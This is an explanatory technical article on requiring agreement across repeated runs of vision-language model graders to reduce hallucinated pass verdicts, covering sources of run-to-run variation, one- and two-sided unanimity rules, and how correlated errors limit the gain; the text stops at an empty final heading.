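# Requiring agreement across repeated runs to reduce hallucinated verdicts from vision-language model graders

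## How vision-language models grade, and why their verdicts change between runs

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers use such models as graders. A grader receives a record of work, most often screenshots from a software agent that operates a computer or camera frames from a robot, and returns a final judgement, called the verdict, which is usually pass or fail. Each call to the grader on the same item is a run.

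Benchmarks for computer-using agents have mostly relied on scripts that inspect a file or a database record, and *AgentHorizon* (2026) points out that every task needs its own script. A vision-language model grader avoids this work because it needs only the instruction and the record of the agent's run. But it can report something that the images do not show, and a verdict based on such a report is a hallucinated verdict. It can also return a different verdict when given the same material again. A common safeguard uses this inconsistency by running the grader several times and accepting a verdict only if every run gives it, in the hope that an invented detail will not appear every time. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on why verdicts change and on which items they change.

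### What a grader receives and what it writes

Designers disagree about how much to show a grader. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three graders for agents that work on websites. The WebVoyager grader receives every screenshot (or the last 30 of a long session) and the agent's final answer, but no log of the agent's actions. WebJudge receives the full action log and a selection of relevant screenshots, but not the final answer, because the agent may have made it up. Rosset and colleagues' own grader, the Universal Verifier, receives both the log and the answer. It also uses a rubric, a list of success criteria that a model writes from the task without seeing the session, and selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion.

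Robot grading can be much simpler. In *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), the models saw nine frames from each of two cameras and were asked one fixed question, whether the robot had completed the instruction. *AgentHorizon* describes a more elaborate "agentic judge", which has tools for searching the session, whereas a "direct judge" gets a fixed record in one request. Two runs of an agentic judge on the same item may therefore use different images.

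The simplest output is a number. The robot graders in *Keep or Roll Back?* returned the probability of the answer "yes". Most graders write an explanation and a verdict, and an ordinary program then has to find the verdict in the text. This step can fail. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had language models compare pairs of written answers, and about 24% of one model's replies yielded no verdict because they reached the length limit before the verdict, which was due at the end. Ayyagari attributes this partly to an unusually small allowance for reasoning. Forcing the model to fill in named fields reduced the failures to about zero.

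Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, use such fields for mathematics exams. Their grader receives a cropped image of one handwritten answer, a list of criteria with points attached, and general instructions (accept equivalent methods, ignore crossed-out work). It returns a justification for the examiner, feedback for the student, and a true or false value for each criterion. Separate code adds up the points. The justification comes before the true/false values, so the model bases each value partly on what it has just written about the image, including any details it invented.

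A task from *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office work on Windows, shows how that happens. The agent must open config.json in the editor VS Code, format it with the built-in command and save it. Suppose an agent formats the file but doesn't save it. The last screenshot shows tidy text and, on the file's tab, the dot that VS Code uses to mark unsaved changes. The grader writes that the file is correctly formatted and that a message confirms the save, and it returns "pass", even though no screenshot contains such a message. On another run over the same screenshots, the grader might mention the dot and return "fail".

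If the agent had saved the file with a keyboard shortcut, the same invented message would have supported a correct verdict. Hallucination and error are therefore different, and accuracy figures count only errors.

The example is made up, but published cases are similar. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that types the right formula into a spreadsheet but closes the window before saving. Every frame looks correct, but the checking script fails the task. *OpenComputer* (2026) reports that decisive mistakes on a crowded desktop are often tiny on the screen, such as two entries typed into one cell instead of two separate cells. Its grader agreed with human annotators on 95 of 120 tasks, compared with 113 for hand-written checks. Li and colleagues traced false passes to cases where the action log suggested success while another window hid the actual state.

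### The two errors and the measures built on them

A false accept is a failed item that the grader passes, and a false reject is a successful item that it does not pass. The counts below are invented for illustration and assume 100 items, of which 60 truly succeeded.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly succeeded | 54 | 6 (false rejects) | 60 |
| Truly failed | 8 (false accepts) | 32 | 40 |
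| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Precision is the share of passed items that truly succeeded, here 54 of 62, or 87%. Recall is the share of successful items that the grader passes, 54 of 60, or 90%. Negative predictive value is the share of failed items that truly failed, 32 of 38, or 84%. Precision matters most to someone who trains a new agent on the passed items, since each false accept teaches the agent something wrong. Negative predictive value matters to someone who discards or repairs the failed items.

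So far, "pass" has been the positive class, so a false accept is a false positive. Many inspection systems instead count "defect found" as positive. For the same grader, the 8 false accepts then become false negatives, precision becomes 32 of 38, and recall becomes 32 of 40. A claim that a method "cuts false positives" is therefore unclear unless the reader knows which class is positive, so the terms "false accept" and "false reject" are safer.

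### Why identical requests give different verdicts

The most obvious reason verdicts change between runs is that the software deliberately picks the model's words at random. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities, which the software uses to draw a token at random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives this as the unsurprising reason why a repeated question gets different answers. A setting called temperature, T, controls the draw by giving a token with score z a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If "pass" has probability 0.7 and "fail" 0.3 at T = 1, lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of "pass" to 0.84. At T = 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token.

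The draw that decides the verdict often comes well before the word "pass" or "fail". Once a run has produced the words "a message confirms", everything later builds on them. Many current models also generate a long reasoning trace before the visible reply, and providers commonly hide some or all of it, so someone comparing two opposite verdicts may not be able to see where the runs diverged. Together, the draws give each item a pass probability p, the chance that a single run passes it.

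The share of variation that comes from sampling differs between models. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), models scored the same essays repeatedly. The chosen temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repetitions, and one model became fully deterministic at temperature 0.

Contrary to a common assumption, a grader's verdicts can change between runs even at temperature 0. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested aisev, the open-source safety-evaluation tool of Japan's AI Safety Institute. Its code called the grader without setting a temperature or random seed, so the provider silently applied its default temperature of 1.0. Items near the decision boundary flipped between pass and fail across identical runs, with disagreement on a single item reaching about 50% over 20 runs. Setting the temperature to 0 made flips rarer but did not eliminate them.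 Over 690 calls, which covered two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations, one or two of seven borderline items remained irreproducible even when the model could only choose its most likely token. Because the test used only seven borderline items, it cannot show how common such flips are in ordinary use.

Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 have dropped the temperature setting. The *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, warns that version 4.7 still accepts a temperature value but ignores it. An old grading script can therefore keep setting temperature to 0 with no effect.

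The variation that remains at temperature 0 comes from arithmetic. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum affects the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again, but adding the two 4s first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the processor chooses an order of summation that suits the batch's size. The same request can therefore give slightly different scores depending on how many other requests are in its batch. The Thinking Machines post, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, gives this varying load as the main reason that nearly all commercial endpoints are nondeterministic.

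The differences are in the last digits and usually change nothing. But when the top two tokens have almost equal scores, a last-digit change can reverse their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes. One reversal early in a reasoning trace can change the rest of the text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect on a small reasoning model that always took its most likely token. When only the type and number of processors and the batch size changed, the model's accuracy on a mathematics contest varied with a standard deviation of up to 9%. Using 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones almost eliminated the variation. A team that runs its own grader can choose 32-bit numbers and accept the extra computation, but a customer of a commercial service generally has no such choice.

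### How large the variation is

Schaus and Ronval graded one geometry exam four times with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast Google model that can read images. With 435 scripts and 28 criteria, each run produced 12,180 criterion judgements. All four runs agreed on 97.07% of them, split three to one on 2.09% and split evenly on 0.84%.

That is very steady, but small inconsistencies add up when a result depends on many judgements. Only 49.0% of students received the same total in all four runs. The pass or fail result was steadier, changing for 23 students (5.3%), because most totals were far enough from the pass mark not to cross it.

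Verdicts change much more often in studies of pairwise judging, in which a model reads two answers and names the better one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave 29 comparisons to two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of runs disagreed with the most common verdict for that comparison. Disagreement exceeded 20% for 28% of the comparisons and reached 56% for one, which was possible because the models could also declare a tie. At temperature 0, the models' averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

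These numbers probably overstate run-to-run noise. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of nearly equal quality. When the models scored them separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, and GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer, so some of the "flips" are consistent responses to a changed input.

Ayyagari's experiment avoids the shuffling. It kept the order fixed and the temperature at 0, and it repeated 5,000 comparisons ten times. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, two runs disagreed on 4.94% of comparisons on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost perfectly steady on the same comparisons, at 0.13%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 9.71% on another benchmark. The corresponding figure for the exam criteria is 1.61%. (Yagubyan's measure is a different one: if ten runs split nine to one, it gives 10%, whereas Ayyagari's share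 of disagreeing pairs is 20%.)

The form of the question plausibly matters a good deal, but it may not explain the whole gap, because the exam study also used a newer model and the pairwise studies used only text. A judge can find the answer to "Did the student include the negative root?" on the page, but when asked "Which of these two good essays is better?" it must choose one even if neither is better. Checking whether a file was saved is closer to the exam question, provided that the screenshots show it.

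### Why borderline items carry most of the variation

If a grader gives one of two possible verdicts on an item with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is about 4% at p = 0.98, 18% at p = 0.9 and 50% at p = 0.5. Rounding differences also affect close items most, since they can only reverse tokens whose scores are nearly tied. A modest average flip rate can therefore hide the difference between a large majority of items whose verdicts never change and a few whose verdicts are close to a coin toss.

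Ayyagari's results fit this pattern. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.5% of the comparisons gave the same verdict in all ten runs, and on the remaining 12.5% two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Judges differed mainly in how many comparisons they gave inconsistent verdicts on, and the rate of disagreement within those comparisons was similar across judges. In the exam study, the 23 students whose result changed had an average score of 19.88, just below the pass mark of 20. The least stable criteria belonged to an open-ended proof, where the grader had to decide whether an argument was sufficient. Yagubyan also reports a flip rate of 23.6% for "hard" questions and 2.9% for "easy" ones, but the study defines difficulty by flip rate, so this comparison shows only that the instability is unevenly spread.

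Borderline here means borderline for the grader, even if the item is clear to a person. A person who knows VS Code sees at once that the dot on the tab means unsaved changes, but a grader that detects the dot in only half of its runs has a p near 0.5 on that item. A grader can also be consistently wrong, with a p of 0.98 on an item that plainly failed. An unstable error is a wrong verdict that appears in only some runs on an item, so running the grader again may expose it. A repeated error is a wrong verdict that appears in every run, or nearly every run, so running the same grader again will mostly reproduce it.

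## How the all-runs-must-agree rule is applied

The unanimity rule, under which a verdict counts only if every run gives it, needs no training and no second model, only a short program around the existing grader:

1. Fix the evidence and the prompt. Save the screenshots, any action log and the exact wording of the question.
2. Send this material to the grader in k separate calls. The implementer sets k in advance, often at 3.
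3. Parse each reply to extract one verdict.
4. Compare the k verdicts.
5. If all k agree, accept the verdict. If they split, reject the item or leave it undecided, depending on the form of the rule.

The first step matters because, if each run used fresh screenshots, the vote would reflect changes on the screen as well as variation in the grader. With an agentic judge, the implementer can give every run the same session but can't control which images each run opens.

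### The one-sided and two-sided forms

In the one-sided form, an item passes only if every run passes it, and any split counts as a fail. *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) offers this as the stricter of two voting options for rewarding an agent during training. In the two-sided form, all runs must agree for either a pass or a fail. A split leaves the item undecided, and the implementer discards it or sends it to a person. Users of this form need to know how reliable both verdicts are, so *CUARewardBench* (2025) reports precision and negative predictive value for its unanimous vote.

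With three runs there are four possible votes:

| Pass–fail votes | One-sided rule | Two-sided rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2–1 | Fail | Undecided | Pass |
| 1–2 | Fail | Undecided | Fail |
| 0–3 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In the config.json example, the agent formatted the file but did not save it. Suppose two runs report the invented confirmation message and the third mentions the dot on the tab. The majority rule passes the item 2–1, which is a false accept. The one-sided rule fails it, and the two-sided rule leaves it for a person, who can look at the tab. If the agent did save the file and one run misread the tab, the vote is again 2–1, but the majority rule is right and the one-sided rule produces a false reject. Because the votes are identical, no voting rule can get both cases right.

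Both forms pass exactly the same items, so either works for someone who keeps only the passed items, for example to train a new agent. The one-sided form fails even items that two of three runs passed, so a fail is weak evidence that the agent failed. For repairing or studying failures, it is better to use the two-sided form or a reversed one-sided rule that fails an item only if every run fails it.

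The two-sided form reduces coverage, the share of items that receive a verdict. In the exam study by Schaus and Ronval, a four-run unanimity rule on each criterion would have left the examiner a manageable 357 judgements, about 3% of the total. In reinforcement learning, where the training program needs a reward for each attempt, the implementer must either drop the undecided attempts or convert them into fails. Converting them turns the two-sided form back into the one-sided form.

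### How unanimity differs from choosing the commonest answer

Voting over repeated samples from one language model goes back to a method called self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) described in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had models write out their reasoning on arithmetic and common-sense questions, sampled 40 replies to each question and took the most common final answer. With Google's PaLM-540B, this method got 74.4% accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 56.5% for a single reply built from the most likely tokens.

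Wang and colleagues argue that different sound lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while faulty ones are less likely to agree. The right answer can therefore be the most common one even if fewer than half of the replies contain it. Pass/fail verdicts lack this advantage because every wrong run gives the same wrong verdict. If a grader invents the confirmation message in 60% of its runs, a majority vote will usually pass the unsaved file, and adding runs makes this more likely. If three runs must all agree on a pass, the file will pass only about 22% of the time.

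The two methods also differ in aim. Self-consistency tries to answer every question as accurately as possible, while the unanimity rule gives up some answers, or some valid passes, to make the remaining passes more trustworthy. Wang and colleagues found that the share of replies backing the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and they suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. The unanimity rule uses the same measure of agreement, with the threshold set at 100%.

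### The number of runs, the temperature and the context

Published methods that choose the most common answer vary widely in how many runs they use. *BrowserArena* (2025) takes the majority of five runs when vision-language models compare two web agents. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026), each of three judge models runs 32 times per task. Wang and colleagues advise starting with 5 or 10 runs because accuracy levels off quickly.

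These numbers do not apply to a unanimity rule. More runs make a majority result steadier, but under unanimity they also make the rule stricter, because each run is another chance for disagreement. An item that a single run passes 98% of the time would pass all 32 runs only about half the time. A small k therefore makes sense, and it can be even, because a tie is treated like any other disagreement.

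At k = 2, the majority rule and the two-sided unanimity rule are the same, because one vote out of two is not a majority. *UVLM* (Perez and Fusco, 2026) describes a tool for asking vision-language models questions about batches of images, with an optional majority vote over 2 to 5 runs. The tool reports a consensus only if more than half of the runs agree. The vote uses two runs by default, so both must agree unless the user changes that setting.

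Requiring repeated runs to agree is not a useful test if the runs can hardly differ. Perez and Fusco benchmarked eight models on 120 photographs of French streets, asking each question three times at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. These settings help reproducibility but remove most of the variation that a vote relies on. One model, LLaVA 34B in its direct-answer mode, found no sidewalk in any of the photographs and was right on 15.8% of them. Agreement between such runs cannot show whether the model's answers would have varied under other settings.

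An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that a higher temperature can make individual replies less accurate. On multiple-choice algebra questions, a small model scored 23.6% when it always took the most likely token and 19.7% on average with a single random sample. A vote over ten random samples scored 25.3%. A vote over ten replies from beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring continuations and so produces similar texts, scored only 21.2%. Randomness seems to have made the single reply worse and the vote better, though the single-sample score varied a good deal between trials. A majority vote can correct one run's error, but under the one-sided rule a single error is enough to reject a valid item, so there is less reason to raise the temperature far above the model's normal setting.

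If a provider does not let customers set the temperature, the implementer can only measure the variation, by grading a sample of items repeatedly and counting how often the runs disagree. If they never do, the grader may be consistent on those items, or the setup may be suppressing the variation. For example, some client programs store replies and return them when a request is repeated, so the second and third runs only duplicate the first.

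Each call also needs a fresh context. If the second request continues the first conversation, the model's input includes its earlier verdict and explanation, so it can build on details it invented the first time, such as a confirmation message. Asking for three verdicts in one reply has the same problem. An agentic judge also needs its notes and search history cleared between runs.

### What the runs must agree on

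The simplest version of the rule compares only verdicts, as self-consistency compares only final answers. Wang and colleagues show the weakness of this with a question about whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. One sampled reply correctly answered no but relied on population figures that were not quite right. Similarly, three runs might all pass the config.json task, one because of an invented message, another because it misread the tab, and the third because it assumed that the editor saves automatically. The rule would count this as a unanimous pass even though no two runs agree about what happened.

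A stricter version requires all runs to cite the same evidence. Each run names the screenshot and the visible detail it relies on, in fixed fields that a program can compare. This would reject the 3–0 vote above, but it would also reject some correct passes, because a successful task often leaves more than one piece of evidence. One run may cite the missing dot and another the save command in the log. This version is easiest to justify where a false accept has serious consequences and a person can review what the rule rejects.

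Agreement between runs is stronger evidence against hallucination when the output is specific. *ALIGN* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2025) locates road crashes in Bangladesh by having a model compare news reports with screenshots of maps. Because the model sometimes reported map labels that were not there, the system makes three independent runs and computes the distances between the coordinates they return, on the assumption that a severe hallucination is unlikely to recur in exactly the same form. This assumption is more plausible for coordinates than for pass/fail verdicts, because a wrong location can be almost anywhere on the map, so two wrong runs are less likely to match by chance.

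Coordinates from repeated runs almost never match exactly, so an agreement rule for them needs a tolerance. Chowdhury and Hossain's two human annotators placed the same crash about 0.11 km apart on average, so a cutoff far below that would require runs to agree more closely than people do.

On 77 articles, the mean error was 0.593 km for the full system and 12.707 km without the voting step. The median changed much less, from 0.462 km without voting to 0.265 km with it, which suggests that voting mainly removed a few very large errors. The comparison is imperfect because the system returned a location for only 71 articles without voting. Chowdhury and Hossain also report that some plausible but wrong locations survived in highly ambiguous cases.

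*Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent trained with rewards from a vision-language model, which scores each session 1 for failure, 3 for partial success or 5 for full success. The method takes the most frequent of three scores, so 5, 5 and 3 give a 5, and the 3 has no effect. Because the scale has more than two values, all three scores can differ. No score is then the most frequent, and the program needs a rule for that case (the mode function in Python's standard library returns whichever score came first).

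The equivalent of the one-sided unanimity rule here is to take the lowest score. The session with 5, 5 and 3 then gets a 3, and a session counts as a full success only if all three runs give it a 5. Whether this is better than taking the most frequent score depends on how much an undeserved 5 harms training. Wu and colleagues report 88.3% exact agreement between their most frequent score and the majority label of three human annotators on a sample of 100 sessions. That figure covers only the combined score, so it doesn't show how much the repetition contributed.

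### Unparseable replies and stopping early

Parsing fails more often with some models than with others. In Perez and Fusco's benchmark, it never failed with some models, but one small model that had to reason before answering produced no usable answer in 10.9% of its runs. If these failures were independent, about 29% of items would have at least one in three runs. The way failed parses are handled can therefore affect more items than real disagreement does.

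UVLM leaves failed parses out of the vote but counts them when it computes the share of runs that agree. If three runs return "yes", "yes" and a response that can't be parsed, the answer is "yes" with two-thirds agreement, which counts as a consensus. With one "yes" and two failures, the share is one third and there is no consensus. This is a reasonable compromise for a majority vote. Under a unanimity rule, leaving out the failures would turn a three-run test into a two-run or one-run test. Counting every failure as a dissent keeps the test strict but rejects valid items because of formatting faults. A middle course is to repeat the failed call once or twice and, if the repeats also fail, treat the verdict as missing and the item as not unanimous. Repeating without limit is riskier because reasoning may hit the length limit more often on hard items, and the run that finally produces a verdict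 may be unusually short.

When the expected answer line is missing, UVLM's parser searches the whole reply for a usable answer, which can hide the fact that a reply was truncated. The same small model hit the length limit on 30 of the 120 sidewalk questions, yet Perez and Fusco count no failed parses among them. Some of those votes may have come from replies cut off before the model reached a conclusion.

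The remaining choice is whether to finish all k runs. Under the one-sided rule, the first fail settles the outcome, and further calls only cost money. Under the two-sided rule, calls can stop early only once two runs disagree. Stopping early saves most on items that the grader usually fails, whereas an item that passes always needs all k calls. It also requires making the calls one after another instead of at the same time, so accepted items take longer. Stopping at the first fail also loses information, because nobody can tell later whether the full vote would have been 2–1 or 0–3, or what the majority rule would have decided. A team still choosing between rules should therefore complete every run on a trial set and keep every explanation along with the votes. Perez and Fusco saved the full reasoning of the first run only, so whenever that run was outvoted, the stored explanation supports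 the rejected answer.

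## What repetition does to the error rates

Suppose a single run passes a truly successful item with probability s and a truly failed one with probability f. If the runs are independent, the chance that k runs all pass an item is sᵏ for a successful item and fᵏ for a failed one. Both shrink as k grows, but fᵏ shrinks faster whenever f is smaller than s, and the unanimity rule relies on this difference.

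### The calculation when all items are alike

If 400 of 1,000 items truly succeeded, one run of a grader with s = 0.9 and f = 0.2 would pass 360 successful items and 120 failed ones. The table compares this with stricter and looser rules (fractional counts are long-run averages).

| Rule | Valid passes | False accepts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 360 | 120 | 75.0% | 90.0% |
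| Both of two runs | 324 | 24 | 93.1% | 81.0% |
| All of three runs | 291.6 | 4.8 | 98.4% | 72.9% |
| At least two of three runs | 388.8 | 62.4 | 86.2% | 97.2% |

Precision rises this quickly because each unanimous run multiplies the ratio of successful to failed items by s/f, which is 4.5 here. That ratio is 400 to 600 before grading, so after three runs there are about 61 valid passes for every false accept.

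Under the majority rule, a successful item passes with probability s³ + 3s²(1 − s), or 0.972. The same formula with f in place of s gives 0.104 for a failed item. Majority voting reduces both false accepts and false rejects, whereas unanimity reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. Unanimity over three runs produces 57.6 fewer false accepts than the majority rule, but also 97.2 fewer valid passes.

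Fail verdicts become less reliable under the one-sided rule. Negative predictive value drops from 92.3% with one run to 84.6% with three, because 108.4 successful items now count as fails. The two-sided rule gives a negative predictive value of 99.9% but leaves 396 of the 1,000 items undecided.

Doctors face the same choice when they combine diagnostic tests, and medical statisticians also use the name "unanimity rule". *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reports that requiring two positive results usually makes a positive diagnosis more reliable and a negative one less so, but that this can fail when the tests are highly correlated among patients with the same true condition. Repeated runs of one grader are likely to be correlated in this way.

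### When each item has its own pass probability

The calculation above gives every failed item the same chance of passing, but in practice that chance varies from item to item. The exam study by Schaus and Ronval had about 102 even splits, whereas it would have had about 4 if all judgements had been equally stable and overall agreement had been the same.

An item with pass probability p passes all k runs with probability pᵏ, so the share of a group that passes all k runs is the average of pᵏ over its items. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) defines Pass^k this way for AI systems that must succeed at a task k times in a row. The independence calculation instead averages p first and then raises the result to the k-th power, which gives a smaller number. For example, if one failed item never passes and another passes 40% of the time, the average p is 0.2. With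 two runs, the independence calculation gives 0.2² = 0.04, while the average of p² is 0.08.

The average of pᵏ can never be the smaller of the two. Let m be the average of p. The curve pᵏ bends upwards, so it lies on or above its tangent at m:

pᵏ ≥ mᵏ + k·mᵏ⁻¹·(p − m)

Averaging both sides over the items removes the last term, because p − m averages to zero, so the average of pᵏ is at least mᵏ. For two or more runs, the two are equal only if every item has the same p. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) apply the inequality to the opposite event, at least one success in n attempts. They show that its probability, averaged over problems of varying difficulty, is never higher than independence predicts.

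*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) examines the same problem in systems where several separately written programs vote on each output. It proves that the programs fail independently only if the chance that a program fails is practically constant across inputs. In one of the paper's examples, the system needed 17 programs to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, while the formula that assumes independence gave 5.

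Separate calls in fresh contexts can still be correlated. Popov and Littlewood (2004) explain in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* that two programs can fail independently on any given input and still tend to fail together on an input drawn at random, because some inputs are hard for both. Likewise, two runs on the same config.json screenshots may be independent of each other. But if all we know is that a run wrongly passed some item, that item is more likely than average to be one that misleads the grader, so a second run is more likely to pass it too.

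Bay and Yearick found that nearly all the dependence between repeated attempts came from differences between problems. They used a public log of a small language model's answers to 500 mathematics problems, with 256 answers per problem in each of five sessions. Across the whole set, the correlation between two attempts at the same problem was about 0.40. On a fixed problem, the success rate barely changed from session to session, and the corresponding correlation was about 0.0007.

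### The floor on false accepts

Suppose a fraction *a* of the failed items have *p* = 1, so the grader passes them every time. They contribute *a* to the average of *p*ᵏ for any *k*, so the false-accept rate cannot fall below *a*. As *k* grows, the contribution of the other failed items shrinks to zero and the rate approaches *a*. A pass probability slightly below 1 makes little practical difference, since an item with *p* = 0.98 still passes all three runs 94% of the time.

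The earlier example changes a great deal once it includes such items. Keep the same averages, 0.9 for successful items and 0.2 for failed ones, but divide each group in two:

- Of the 600 failed items, 60 always pass and 540 pass with probability 1/9.
- Of the 400 successful items, 320 always pass and 80 pass with probability 0.5.

The two graders give exactly the same results on a single run, but their results differ sharply under the unanimity rule.

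| Runs (all must pass) | Valid passes | False accepts | Precision | Precision if items were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 120 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 340 | 66.7 | 83.6% | 93.1% |
| 3 | 330 | 60.7 | 84.5% | 98.4% |
| 4 | 325 | 60.1 | 84.4% | 99.6% |
| Limit | 320 | 60 | 84.2% | 100% |

The second run helps most, removing about 53 false accepts but also 20 valid passes. The third removes about 6 more false accepts and 10 more valid passes, yet precision still rises slightly. The fourth removes 5 more valid passes but less than one false accept, and precision falls.

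An extra run raises precision only if the successful items that have survived so far pass it at a higher rate than the surviving failed items. At the third run, 97.1% of the surviving successful items pass, compared with 91.1% of the failed ones. At the fourth run, the failed items pass slightly more often, at 98.9% compared with 98.5%. By then, almost every remaining failed item is one that the grader always passes, while its verdicts on some of the successful items still vary.

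Eckhardt and Lee found a comparable turning point for majority voting. In one of their examples, the failure probability was lowest with seven programs, and adding more increased it.

Unanimity's advantage over majority voting also shrinks. On the divided items, two-of-three voting keeps 360 valid passes and lets through 78.5 false accepts, for a precision of 82.1%. Requiring all three runs to agree raises precision by only 2.4 percentage points, compared with 12.2 points when all items were alike, and still loses 30 valid passes.

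Requiring agreement can even reduce precision from the second run onward. Suppose the grader always passes 20% of the failed items, never passes the other 80%, and passes each successful item with probability p = 0.9. The average pass rates are again 0.2 and 0.9, but now every false accept recurs on all runs, while the false rejects vary from run to run. Precision falls from 75.0% with one run to 73.0% with two and 70.8% with three, because each extra run removes only valid passes. This is an extreme form of the exception that Fanshawe and colleagues describe.

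### Measuring the correlation between runs

One number summarises how far a group of items departs from independence. The between-run correlation, written ρ, is the variance of p across the items divided by its largest possible value for that average:

ρ = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

It is 0 when all items have the same p, and 1 when every item either always passes or never passes. In the divided example it is 0.44 for both failed and successful items.

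The variance of p is the average of p² minus m², so the chance that two runs both pass an item is

m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

For the failed items this gives 0.04 + 0.44 × 0.16, or about 0.111, which corresponds to the 66.7 false accepts in the table. The formula is exact for two runs, no matter how p varies between items.

Shoukri, Elkum and Walter (2006), in *Interval estimation and optimal design for the within-subject coefficient of variation*, give the probabilities of the other outcomes under the same model. Two runs disagree with probability 2m(1 − m)(1 − ρ). A team can therefore estimate ρ by grading items with known true outcomes twice each and counting the disagreements. The counts below are the expected averages for 150 such items in the divided example.

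| | Both pass | Split | Both fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly failed | 10 | 16 | 64 | 90 |
| Truly succeeded | 51 | 6 | 3 | 60 |

Of the 180 runs on the failed items, 36 returned a pass, so m is 0.2. Independent runs would split on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, of the items, but only 16 of 90 split, or 17.8%. The estimate of ρ is therefore 1 − 17.8/32, or 0.44. The same calculation also gives 0.44 for the successful items. This quantity is Scott's π, a measure of agreement between two raters. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* identifies Scott's π with the intraclass form of the kappa statistic.

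Small samples make the estimate rough. If two of the 51 successful items that passed both runs had passed only one, the estimate for that group would drop from 0.44 to 0.35.

ρ needs to be estimated separately for successful and failed items. Calculated over all 150 items together, it is 0.71, because the difference between the two groups also counts as correlation. A perfect grader would have a ρ of 1 on the mixed set, even though it makes no errors. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, give this reason for calculating the correlation among items with the same true state. They also prove that two runs per item are enough when some items have labels, if the variation follows the family of curves they assume. Without labels, their model generally needs at least five runs per item.

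Zhang and Martinez measured ρ for seven open-weight language models that judged whether a written answer matched a reference answer, ten times per item. On the version of their benchmark in which half the answers were correct, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93 for every combination of model and prompt. With f = 0.2, correlations in that range would mean that requiring a second run to agree lowers the false-accept rate to between 12% and 19%, instead of the 4% expected if the runs were independent. The models had at most 32 billion parameters and judged only text, and Zhang and Martinez do not claim that the values carry over to other tasks or to proprietary models.

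They also express the correlation as an effective number of runs, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), and found that ten runs were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent runs. This number measures how precisely the runs estimate an average pass rate, so it does not directly give the false-accept rate of a unanimity rule. In their simulations, majority voting over ten independent runs raised accuracy from 86.3% to 99.6%. At a correlation of 0.90, a majority vote over ten runs was right 86.5% of the time, the same as a single run.

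### What two runs cannot reveal

Two runs per item are enough to estimate ρ, but not to find the floor on false accepts. Suppose that p follows a beta distribution (a smooth distribution between 0 and 1) across the items in each group, with the same averages and the same ρ of 0.44 as in the divided example. The results after one and two runs are then identical to those in the table. But after three runs, 46.2 false accepts remain instead of 60.7, and after ten runs, 14.6 remain instead of 60. Precision after ten runs is 95% rather than 84%.

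A team that wants to know what three or five runs achieve should therefore grade its labelled items at least that many times. It should also avoid raising each item's observed pass rate to the k-th power, because, as Tironi and colleagues point out, this overstates the average of pᵏ. If an item passed four of five runs, that calculation gives 0.8³, or 0.51, for three runs. The unbiased method counts how many of the ten possible sets of three runs consist only of passes, which is four, giving 0.40.

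The unbiased method needs at least k runs per item. When k exceeds the number of runs, Tironi and colleagues fit a mixture of beta distributions to the observed counts and average pᵏ over the fitted curve. On mathematics and science questions, they used 10 attempts per question to predict the share of questions that a model would get right 60 times in a row. The average error was 4.89 percentage points, compared with 11.95 for the shortcut.

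Extrapolating this way is risky when a grader repeats the same errors across runs. A beta curve assigns zero probability to p = 1, so the false-accept rate it predicts always tends to zero as k grows, even when the true rate levels off above zero. Most unanimity rules need only a few runs, so it is practical to measure the rate directly and avoid the problem.

### The expected number of calls

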